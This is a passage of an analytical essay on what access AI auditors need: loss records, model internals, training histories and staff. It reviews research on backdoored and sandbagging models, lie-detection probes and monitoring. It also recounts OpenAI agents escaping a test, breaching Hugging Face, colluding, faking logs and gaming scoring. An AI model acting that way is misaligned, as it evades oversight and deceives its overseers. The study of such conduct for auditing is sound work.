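loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. With natural logarithms it is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

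Loss shows how well a developer's training methods are working, which competitors would very much like to know, but it doesn't directly measure hacking or any other dangerous skill. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI companies rarely share such data.

OpenAI did so on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the concern. The record covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had scored them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

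Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Nobody could have calculated this by testing ChatGPT, because the figures describe the models before the later training that turns them into products.

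In October, an overseer studying the pace of AI progress could probably have justified a demand for these records. METR had just assessed whether AI research at Anthropic was accelerating, and an observer quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) guessed that METR's unredacted report contained similar figures, because loss was such a natural thing to look at. The auditor in the example would have had more trouble. It could have argued that a sharp fall in loss might show when a model had become markedly more capable and needed new tests, but the developer could have replied that ordinary capability tests show this more directly. METR's later analysis makes the auditor's reason look much stronger, but the auditor could not have cited that analysis before OpenAI released the data.

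Acme partly solves this problem because it treats a record as relevant if it bears on the overseer's question, whichever answer it supports. If OpenAI's loss had fallen at the same rate throughout, the record would still have helped METR as evidence against an acceleration.

Labor law has also let unions establish relevance as late as the hearing. A union asked CenturyTel of Montana, a telecommunications company, for records of its use of non-union workers. The NLRB (2024) held that the relevance should have been apparent to the company and that, in any event, the union had established it at the hearing. Judge Rogers (2026), writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the NLRB's finding that CenturyTel had broken the law. However, Campbell (2026), in *DC Circ. Upholds NLRB's Ruling Against Mont. Telco*, reports that the company had forfeited its argument that the union justified its request too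 late, so the court's ruling is weak support for late explanations. Even at a hearing, an overseer still has to argue about a document it hasn't read. A judge or other neutral person could help by reading the document privately.

There are good reasons to doubt how much the loss record shows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz relays a worry that the bend in the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though he doubts it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token, so comparing it directly with that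 of OpenAI's models is misleading.

The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains it, namely that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the curve is poor evidence that AI has sped up the research.

These doubts concern necessity more than relevance. Evidence can be useful without being conclusive, and a union doesn't have to show that a document will settle its grievance. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model can hack should ask for hacking tests first. An overseer studying the pace of progress needs the loss record, and probably also records of computing power and later training to interpret it.

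Disclosure would be much easier to justify if developers adopted a proposal in Pachocki's post. He wants them to agree on "common limits", based partly on perplexity, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures, though he sees drawbacks in using loss to set a limit. If a developer accepted such a limit, its models' loss would show whether it had complied, and an overseer checking the limit should get the figures without having to justify the request.

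Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. Confidentiality is a separate ground for refusal, but if a developer claimed its curve was too sensitive to share even with an overseer bound to secrecy, it would now have to explain why two of its main competitors had published theirs.

### The complaint about fishing

Developers can reply that such a loose standard would let an overseer ask for everything and hope to find something, since almost any record at an AI company has some possible bearing on safety. Each request takes up staff time, perhaps that of the people who work on safety, and each copy adds to the risk of a leak. Directors who expect outsiders to read their minutes may also write less in them.

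Labor law sets a low threshold for relevance, but a union must explain any request that isn't presumptively relevant. In *Detroit Edison*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a union's "bare assertion that it needs information" doesn't automatically oblige the employer to supply everything in the manner requested. The D.C. Circuit repeated this in *CenturyTel*. In *Crozer-Chester*, the Third Circuit said the relevance standard itself guards against "fishing expeditions". The hospitals in that case had only limited success, however, because they still had to produce the relevant part of an overbroad request.

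How well this works depends on how strictly courts require an explanation. Crowley Marine had asked the tankermen's union in writing why the arbitration decision mattered. The union filed a charge with the Board before replying, then sent its explanation four days later. The majority thought the union had explained enough, but a dissenting judge wrote that the ruling left only a "flattened, if not phantom, hurdle".

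The dissent's rule is better for AI overseers. Writing a few sentences of explanation takes a regulator or auditor very little effort, and it lets the developer respond to a definite reason or offer a substitute for what was requested. If the explanation would warn a developer suspected of destroying or altering records, the overseer should be able to give its reasons to a judge instead.

Overseers also sometimes make sweeping requests because they can't ask precisely for tests they don't know the developer ran. In Acme, the Supreme Court quoted another court's remark that an employer who prevented a union from studying the facts was making it play "a game of blind man's bluff". A developer worried about sweeping requests could reduce them by supplying a list of the models it has trained, the tests it has run and the records it keeps. That list should be presumed relevant, since the overseer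 needs it to make narrower requests.

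## Access to the model: outputs, internals and what each reveals

When an auditor asks for access to a model's internals, the developer can often reply that the auditor could answer the same question from the outputs. If so, the internals are relevant but not necessary. Researchers can now partly settle such disputes by experiment, and whether outputs are enough varies a good deal with the kind of audit.

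### What an auditor can do at each level

An auditor with black-box access can repeat the practice-network test with different prompts and tools, but a rare success is easy to miss. If the model gets in on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts has about a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and an auditor needs about 300 attempts to push that chance below 5%. Extra attempts help only with the kinds of prompt the auditor has thought of. If training has given the model a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular phrase, an auditor who never types that phrase won't see it.

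With grey-box access, the auditor can multiply the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely a whole reply is, without generating replies until it appears. If the model picks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about software flaws, the probabilities might be 46% for that answer and 45% for the right one, in which case the error is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Charnock and colleagues note that such figures let an evaluator reach statistically significant results with fewer samples.

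With white-box access, the auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. A program can use them to find prompts that get past the model's refusals, including gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. The auditor can also build detectors that use the activations, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, on labeled examples. It can alter the activations while the model runs ("steering") and observe what changes. It can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), for example to remove its refusals.

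### The 2024 case against black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors needed much more than a model's outputs. Until then, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had mainly used black-box testing, and some companies had lobbied to limit auditors' access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

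A finite number of black-box queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions it can't show that none does. The auditor's choice of queries also biases the result, and a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. Black-box access also hides which part of a system is responsible for a behavior. A refusal might come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it, and the auditor can't test the two separately.

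One of their examples concerns flattery. An auditor might suspect that a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Black-box testing can only pile up conversations in which this doesn't happen. With the activations, the auditor could check whether a classifier can tell from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably has nothing to base the flattery on. (The classifier might simply be a poor one, and the paper acknowledges that such methods are imperfect.)

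The paper also proposed "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This would address much of the worry about the weights being stolen.

The paper's survey of techniques showed convincingly that white-box auditors have more tools. It was less clear that they reach more correct conclusions, especially as the paper acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive and that human-written prompts were among the most effective attacks. Researchers have since tested this by planting flaws in models and recording which auditors find them.

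### Tests with planted flaws

The best-known test is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They taught it 52 supposed biases, such as higher scores for movie recommendations and needless decimal places, and then trained it to conceal what it was doing. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

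The losing team lacked both the model's weights and its training data, so its loss can't be attributed to the lack of white-box access alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success in the game relied heavily on samples of the training data. The game is therefore better evidence for letting auditors see training data than for letting them see weights. It is weak evidence for either, because only one team lacked this access.

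*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, whose weights are public. Two black-box methods had occasionally worked on the original. Getting the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and getting it to continue a passage about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the replica. However, the researchers found a pattern of activations inside the replica that appeared when it recommended a movie or added a pointless decimal. The pattern also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers weren't sure that finding it would have led an audit team to the objective.

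An auditor can sometimes get better results from the access it already has by putting in more effort. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools that solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a larger scale, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behavior 35.5% of the time. Black-box tools in which a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts worked best, raising the success rate to as much as 58.0%. White-box tools raised the rate from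 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but did little on models that had learned their behavior from example conversations. Steering the models toward honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

These results are evidence against any simple rule that more access means a better audit. They are weaker evidence about what a skilled team could do with internals, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best of late 2026. It sometimes ignored a useful tool, mistook noise for a signal or failed to turn good evidence into a guess. Its best black-box tools also allowed things an ordinary chat window does not, such as choosing the first words of the audited model's reply or having that model continue raw text. An auditor with contractual access to only the public product might not have these tools.

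Fine-tuning matters more when the model may be failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify them. Using outputs and probes, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. The probes did better than reading transcripts but also raised false alarms. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the full ability of every model that was hiding it. Honest models sometimes also improved, so even with training allowed, the team classified only two of the five correctly.

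This result is still useful to an overseer who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because recovering the hidden ability matters more than proving that the model hid it. However, the UK AI Security Institute, where many of the researchers worked, points out that outside testers do not always have access to training. If an auditor of dangerous abilities has to choose, it should probably ask to fine-tune the model before it asks to read the activations. The hidden weakness in this game was artificial, though, and one that arose by accident might respond differently.

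### Model, information and time

Access to the model is only part of what an evaluator needs. Charnock and colleagues separate it from information about the model, such as training data and internal test results, and from the time allowed. They combine the three into access levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | Model access | Information about the model | Time | When it might suit |
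|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Minimal, such as the system prompt and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Adds word probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Adds descriptions of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
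| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and freer fine-tuning | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the evaluation |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Actual evaluations have often been much shorter. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, so an evaluator who has full access to the weights for a week might learn little from them.

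In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers to provide. AL3 was more experimental because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

It would be better for a contract to list the operations an auditor may perform than to name a level of access, because the names are ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box. Even "black-box" access can provide different amounts of information. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor uses only queries, but every query returns a graded score, which gives the auditor more information than a yes or no would.

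Charnock and colleagues allow that word probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation, but conclude that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, a backdoor remains very hard to find from outputs even if the auditor has the full training data.

### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how far these three resources can substitute for one another. They simulated an auditor with a probe and varied how deep into the model it had access, how many queries it had and how large it was, with size representing the auditor's computing power. They trained probes at every combination of the three and scored them on cases held back from training. Combinations with equal scores lie on a level curve, like points of equal height on a map.

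Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

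A discrimination auditor measures a gap between groups in the model's outputs, so the outputs contain what it needs. Its main limit is how many outputs it can average. A developer that allows plenty of queries therefore has a good case for refusing the auditor access to internals.

That case depends on the outputs being genuine. In the second task, the developer sometimes ran the model on a different input and reported that answer as the real one, and the auditor had to tell which answers were honest. A lender could do this by answering a query about a rejected applicant with the result for a similar applicant whom the model approved.

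The researchers scored this task by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose a detector gives every answer a suspicion score. Then

AUROC = P(a random swapped answer scores higher than a random honest one)

with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5.

When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of how many queries the auditor made or how large a probe it used, because a prediction such as "approved" doesn't reveal which applicant it belongs to. Averaged over the other resources, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to AUROC. Access to hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's computation, then added 0.06 for the layer nearest the output, almost nothing for the middle layer, and 0.05 for the layer nearest the input.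 The layer nearest the input probably helped because it still contained information about the applicant the model had actually processed.

Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69. Audits with a single query per model lower the average because they stayed near chance regardless of the access auditors had. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. The simulated developer chose substitutes on which the model was about as confident as on the real input. When the researchers skipped this matching and used the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection. A more determined developer could also try to forge the activations, although faking several layers consistently is harder than changing one answer.

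Of the three tasks, this one is the best argument for access to internals, because no amount of data or computing replaced them. But an auditor who could run the model directly, without the developer relaying the answers, would have much less need to detect a swap.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, the researchers used four language models with public weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. A hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a simple statement was true. One model told to deceive replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The researchers counted a false reply as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly about the same statement.

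With the largest probe, the average AUROC over the four models was:

| What the auditor saw | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.863 |
| Plus word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.904 |
| Plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Plus five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score rose to 0.98. The auditor that scored 0.90 also had access to word probabilities; a strictly black-box auditor, without them, would have scored 0.86. Deeper layers added little, and a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

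The comparison somewhat understates what the reply text reveals. The probe received each reply as a compressed count of its words, without their order, and had no reference to check it against. A person who knew that Bishkek was a city would have caught that lie at once. The figures are more informative about questions the auditor can't already answer.

These results also come from the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested the same probes on three unfamiliar kinds. In the first, the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question from a user with harmful intentions. In the second, it deliberately chose the wrong option on such a question, and in the third it misdescribed its own character. With every layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones.

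More access sometimes made lie detection worse. On the deliberately wrong options, the score for the Llama model fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with all the layers, slightly worse than chance. For probes with access to hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies, by 0.015 to 0.028. The researchers suggest that the extra information made the probes fit the training lies more closely, perhaps by picking up traces of the hidden instruction.

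This is a serious problem for auditors testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that pretends not to know about biological weapons is telling one of the unfamiliar lies. Lie detection with full access scored 0.87 on those denials for the Qwen model but only 0.56 for Llama. Auditors should test a lie detector on the kind of lie they are worried about before relying on it.

### An exchange rate between kinds of access

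If two combinations of resources give equally good audits, an auditor can trade one for the other. Goyal, Cen and Ho call the terms of that trade an exchange rate and suggest that auditors and developers could use it in negotiations.

Suppose an auditor has to check whether a company's assistant lies when a business customer tells it to, and both sides agree that an AUROC of about 0.85 would be good enough. The auditor requests 560 transcripts with word probabilities, which gave 0.847 in the experiment. The developer objects that word probabilities can help an outsider work out the model's size and design. In the experiment, 1,800 transcripts with only the reply text gave 0.850, so the auditor can offer to take 1,800 transcripts without probabilities instead, a little over three times as many.

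If the auditor needs 0.95 because every false alarm leads to an expensive investigation, extra transcripts are no longer a fair substitute for access to hidden layers. Without that access, even 3,000 transcripts reached only 0.90. One hidden layer with 300 transcripts gave 0.953. The developer could still limit what it hands over, since the probe used only a 256-number summary of that layer for each reply, which the developer could compute on its own machines.

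These rates differ so much between models that neither side could be sure of them in advance. On the Mistral model, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities (0.883) were about as good as 180 with one hidden layer (0.884), a rate of nearly 17 to 1. On Qwen, 100 transcripts with the hidden layer scored 0.983, compared with 0.884 for 3,000 with word probabilities. Even the modest trade in the first example would have helped an auditor of Gemma but lowered a Mistral auditor's score from 0.823 to 0.783.

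A sensible contract would therefore specify the quality required of the audit as well as the number of transcripts. The auditor could hold back some labeled transcripts to test its detector, and the developer could agree to supply the hidden layer if the detector fell short of that standard.

The possibility of such trades partly contradicts Charnock and colleagues, who doubted that one kind of access could replace another. They seem right about swapped answers, where no number of yes-or-no outputs helped. But they were too pessimistic about ordinary lies, at least for some models.

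The experiments differ greatly from an audit of a leading commercial model. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. The third used public models much weaker than the best of late 2026, and benchmark transcripts instead of real conversations. The simulated auditor also couldn't choose its next question based on the last answer, which a human investigator would do constantly.

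The scores are also lower bounds, since a better method might get more from the same resources. This helps developers more than auditors, because a high score from outputs alone shows that outputs were enough for that model and task, while a low score doesn't show that the auditor needed internals. An auditor who wants internals should therefore explain why the outputs can't contain the answer, as when the developer reports only a yes or no that may belong to someone else.

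## Access to training history, company records and staff

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. An auditor who then received the main model, weights included, could have measured its hacking skill and perhaps its readiness to cheat. But the auditor could not have learned from testing the weights what OpenAI had rewarded in training, what the model had already done inside the company, whether monitors had covered it there, or what managers knew.

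Training changes a model's weights but doesn't record why they changed. One developer might train a model that never tries to cheat, while another penalizes cheating only when a grader notices it. Both models could look honest in the same test, although the second may have learned to avoid getting caught. Facts about monitoring and management aren't in the weights, because they concern what people did.

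Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about its models: that training did not reward them for subverting its controls, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that no model attempted it in internal use, and that the developer would detect reasoning about it. An outsider with only the finished model can test for the tendency and can partly test whether the reasoning is detectable. The claims about training and internal use concern past events, so checking them requires outside-the-box access.

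### What each kind of evidence can prove

Training data can prove that a model practiced on a task before a test, but a list of tasks may not reveal what the model learned from them. In a training run on May 8, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a way around the block and tried to break through an internal server. In a list of tasks, this would appear as spreadsheet work. An auditor would need a record of the agent's actions and its score to find out whether training rewarded the attempt.

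Checkpoints can help date a behavior. During training at OpenAI, agents left notes for one another on a server, and some used it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, but three days later agents found a new way to exchange messages. OpenAI says these agents had trained while the earlier message board existed. They may have picked up the habit then, though a capable model might also think of it unaided. An auditor could give checkpoints from before and after May the same impossible task and count how often each looked for other agents. Even a clear difference wouldn't identify the cause, because OpenAI was also training this model to be persistent and to collaborate.

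An internal test result is better evidence of what a developer knew than of what the model can do. The July test used ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises whose creators estimate that 30 to 40% are impossible to solve in the intended way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers who investigated the incident, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the exercises. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those answers. An auditor who saw only the scores might therefore have credited the model with skills it had never used.

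An auditor can use logs, such as transcripts of an agent's commands and reasoning, to learn what happened and in what order. But the developer often chooses which logs the auditor sees, and agents can tamper with them. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, the agents had faked records of commands. The fakes the reviewers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An auditor should prefer logs from a system that the model can't alter.

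A clean monitoring log is not evidence that unmonitored models behaved well. For this reason, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators check whether monitors run everywhere a developer uses its models internally. Evaluators would need an inventory of internal uses to compare with the monitored ones. They could then use records of computing power to find uses missing from the inventory, since every running model occupies chips.

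Incident records can show who received a warning and when. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage on July 4, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI made some fixes and resumed the tests on July 7. But such records contain only what someone noticed and wrote down, so a developer with few recorded incidents may be either careful or inattentive.

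A written policy shows what a company told its staff to do. An auditor could compare a rule about when to stop a test with the decision made on June 27, but the rule alone wouldn't show whether anyone on call had read it.

Interviews can supply reasons that nobody wrote down. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took requests from one another. But employees may misremember, know only their own part of the work, or worry about their jobs, and the developer may choose whom the auditor meets. Interviews are often most useful for finding out which documents to request next.

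An auditor has to combine several of these sources to learn what managers knew. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the same account more harshly, as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. Staff messages to those leaders would show what information reached them, and interviews might show how they understood it.

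### Whether testing the final checkpoint comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that this is too late and that meaningful testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo was itself preparing to do such work, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its argument has three premises:

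- Some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release.
- Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model.
- Models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently in them.

The Hugging Face breach strongly supports the premise about internal use. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no pre-release test would have examined it. The rest ran on a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe, so testing those products would have revealed little about the danger inside the company.

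Apollo Research's example of a worse case is a model that tries to corrupt its successor. In its work on internal deployment, Apollo also points out that the nuclear, chemical and aviation industries have rules for handling dangerous products before they go on sale. The comparison supports outside checks before release, but it doesn't determine how much an outsider should see.

The premise about procedures is hard to dispute, since no test of a checkpoint could have predicted that staff would let the June run continue. But an auditor who wasn't embedded might also find such a weakness by visiting twice a year, reading the incident records and questioning the people on call, though perhaps after some harm had already occurred.

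Evidence that models recognize tests is also fairly strong. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), by Apollo's chief executive, reports rates of 1 to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. It also reports that suppressing this awareness made covert harmful behavior more common, so ordinary tests may understate how often models behave this way.

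According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. One of the two versions Apollo examined was an early checkpoint, so earlier access alone did not solve this problem.

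Other kinds of evidence would help when a model can recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research has called for deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with this problem. Logs of ordinary internal work are also useful because nobody staged the situations in them. Good behavior may prove little when a model recognizes a test, but bad behavior is still evidence. The agents at OpenAI knew they were in a test, since they spent days trying to fool its scoring, and they attacked a real company anyway.

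Apollo Research accepts that the need to examine checkpoints throughout training depends on whether scheming is substantially easier to detect during training than at the end. If a model hides scheming equally well throughout, neither checkpoint reviews nor a review of the final model will be enough.

Apollo's argument shows that tests of the final checkpoint miss a great deal, but it doesn't quite establish that an evaluator needs everything an employee can see. Entitling overseers to demand incident records, training scores and selected checkpoints during training might provide much of the same evidence and expose fewer secrets.

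### How much confidence an audit can support

An auditor who relies on a developer's word should claim less than one who has checked the records. Brundage and colleagues based four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on this idea in their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing. They want auditors to have more access at higher levels of assurance. That access can include model internals, training processes and staff interviews.

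| Level | What the auditor relies on and examines | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on company statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
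| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved, so the many assessments that used only public information probably fell below it. Brundage and colleagues found that public information rarely showed the exact conditions of a test or whether a developer had softened or withheld a bad result. Even evaluators with private access often worked under terms that let the developer influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

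The levels would make it harder for a developer to claim that a week of testing had cleared the whole company. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse when one no longer holds. An auditor might conclude, for example, that monitors cover every internal use, assuming the developer adds no new uses. That conclusion would lapse if the developer added one.

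A single number can still mislead, because an audit may be deep but narrow. An investigator could read nearly every transcript from one incident and know nothing about how the company handles the next. A published level should therefore come with a list of what the auditor saw, what it requested but did not receive, and which facts it accepted without verifying.

### METR's frontier risk report

In early 2026, METR ran a broader exercise with four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. METR examined the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information, including how the companies themselves used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of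 agents running on their own without human knowledge.

METR's findings covered means, motive and opportunity. Ordinary tests can measure means, such as whether an agent can write the necessary code. Evidence of motive is harder to get, though METR could read the models' chains of thought. Opportunity depends on what permissions a company gives its agents and how closely it monitors them, so an outsider can hardly assess it without the company's help. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how an evaluator working inside Anthropic found gaps in the company's monitoring, but also found that the models were too poor at key steps to do meaningful damage at that time. An evaluator with access only to the models might have discovered this weakness, but not the gaps in monitoring.

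The companies kept some control over what METR published. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence that METR used in public. METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is still better than trusting four companies to assess themselves.

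The assessment period ended on March 16, and OpenAI dates the first notes between its agents to May. By July, hundreds of agents were working together for days without OpenAI's knowledge, which somewhat resembles the scenario in METR's report. However, they were trying to cheat on a test, not to keep themselves running. The breach shows how quickly a four-week assessment can go out of date, though it neither confirms nor refutes METR's conclusion. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October, and proposes that developers share evidence about internal incidents and about whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment.

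### Six days at OpenAI

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

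The agreement limited them to seven questions. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the question about the test. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. It also excluded everything before June 26 and after July 13. (The pilot that Apollo Research announced with OpenAI in November does cover what training rewards.)

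Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises, so that they could pass impossible ones. Their reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined partly to help the other agents. The researchers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

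The findings depended heavily on how much evidence OpenAI supplied. The researchers had planned a single two-day visit, and OpenAI invited them back twice:

| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80 selected transcripts and part of the message board, then about 200 more transcripts and the full board | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with more time and interviews | A clearer account, but the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity |
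| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts in all, most of them found by a simple search | Over 90% of the message-board activity, and the discovery of faked command records |

OpenAI had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can show how an attack unfolded, but it may leave out the other projects that the attack grew out of. On August 3, the researchers proposed a broader set of data but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting the data would take much longer, but less than two weeks later it provided most of the data covered by a similar request.

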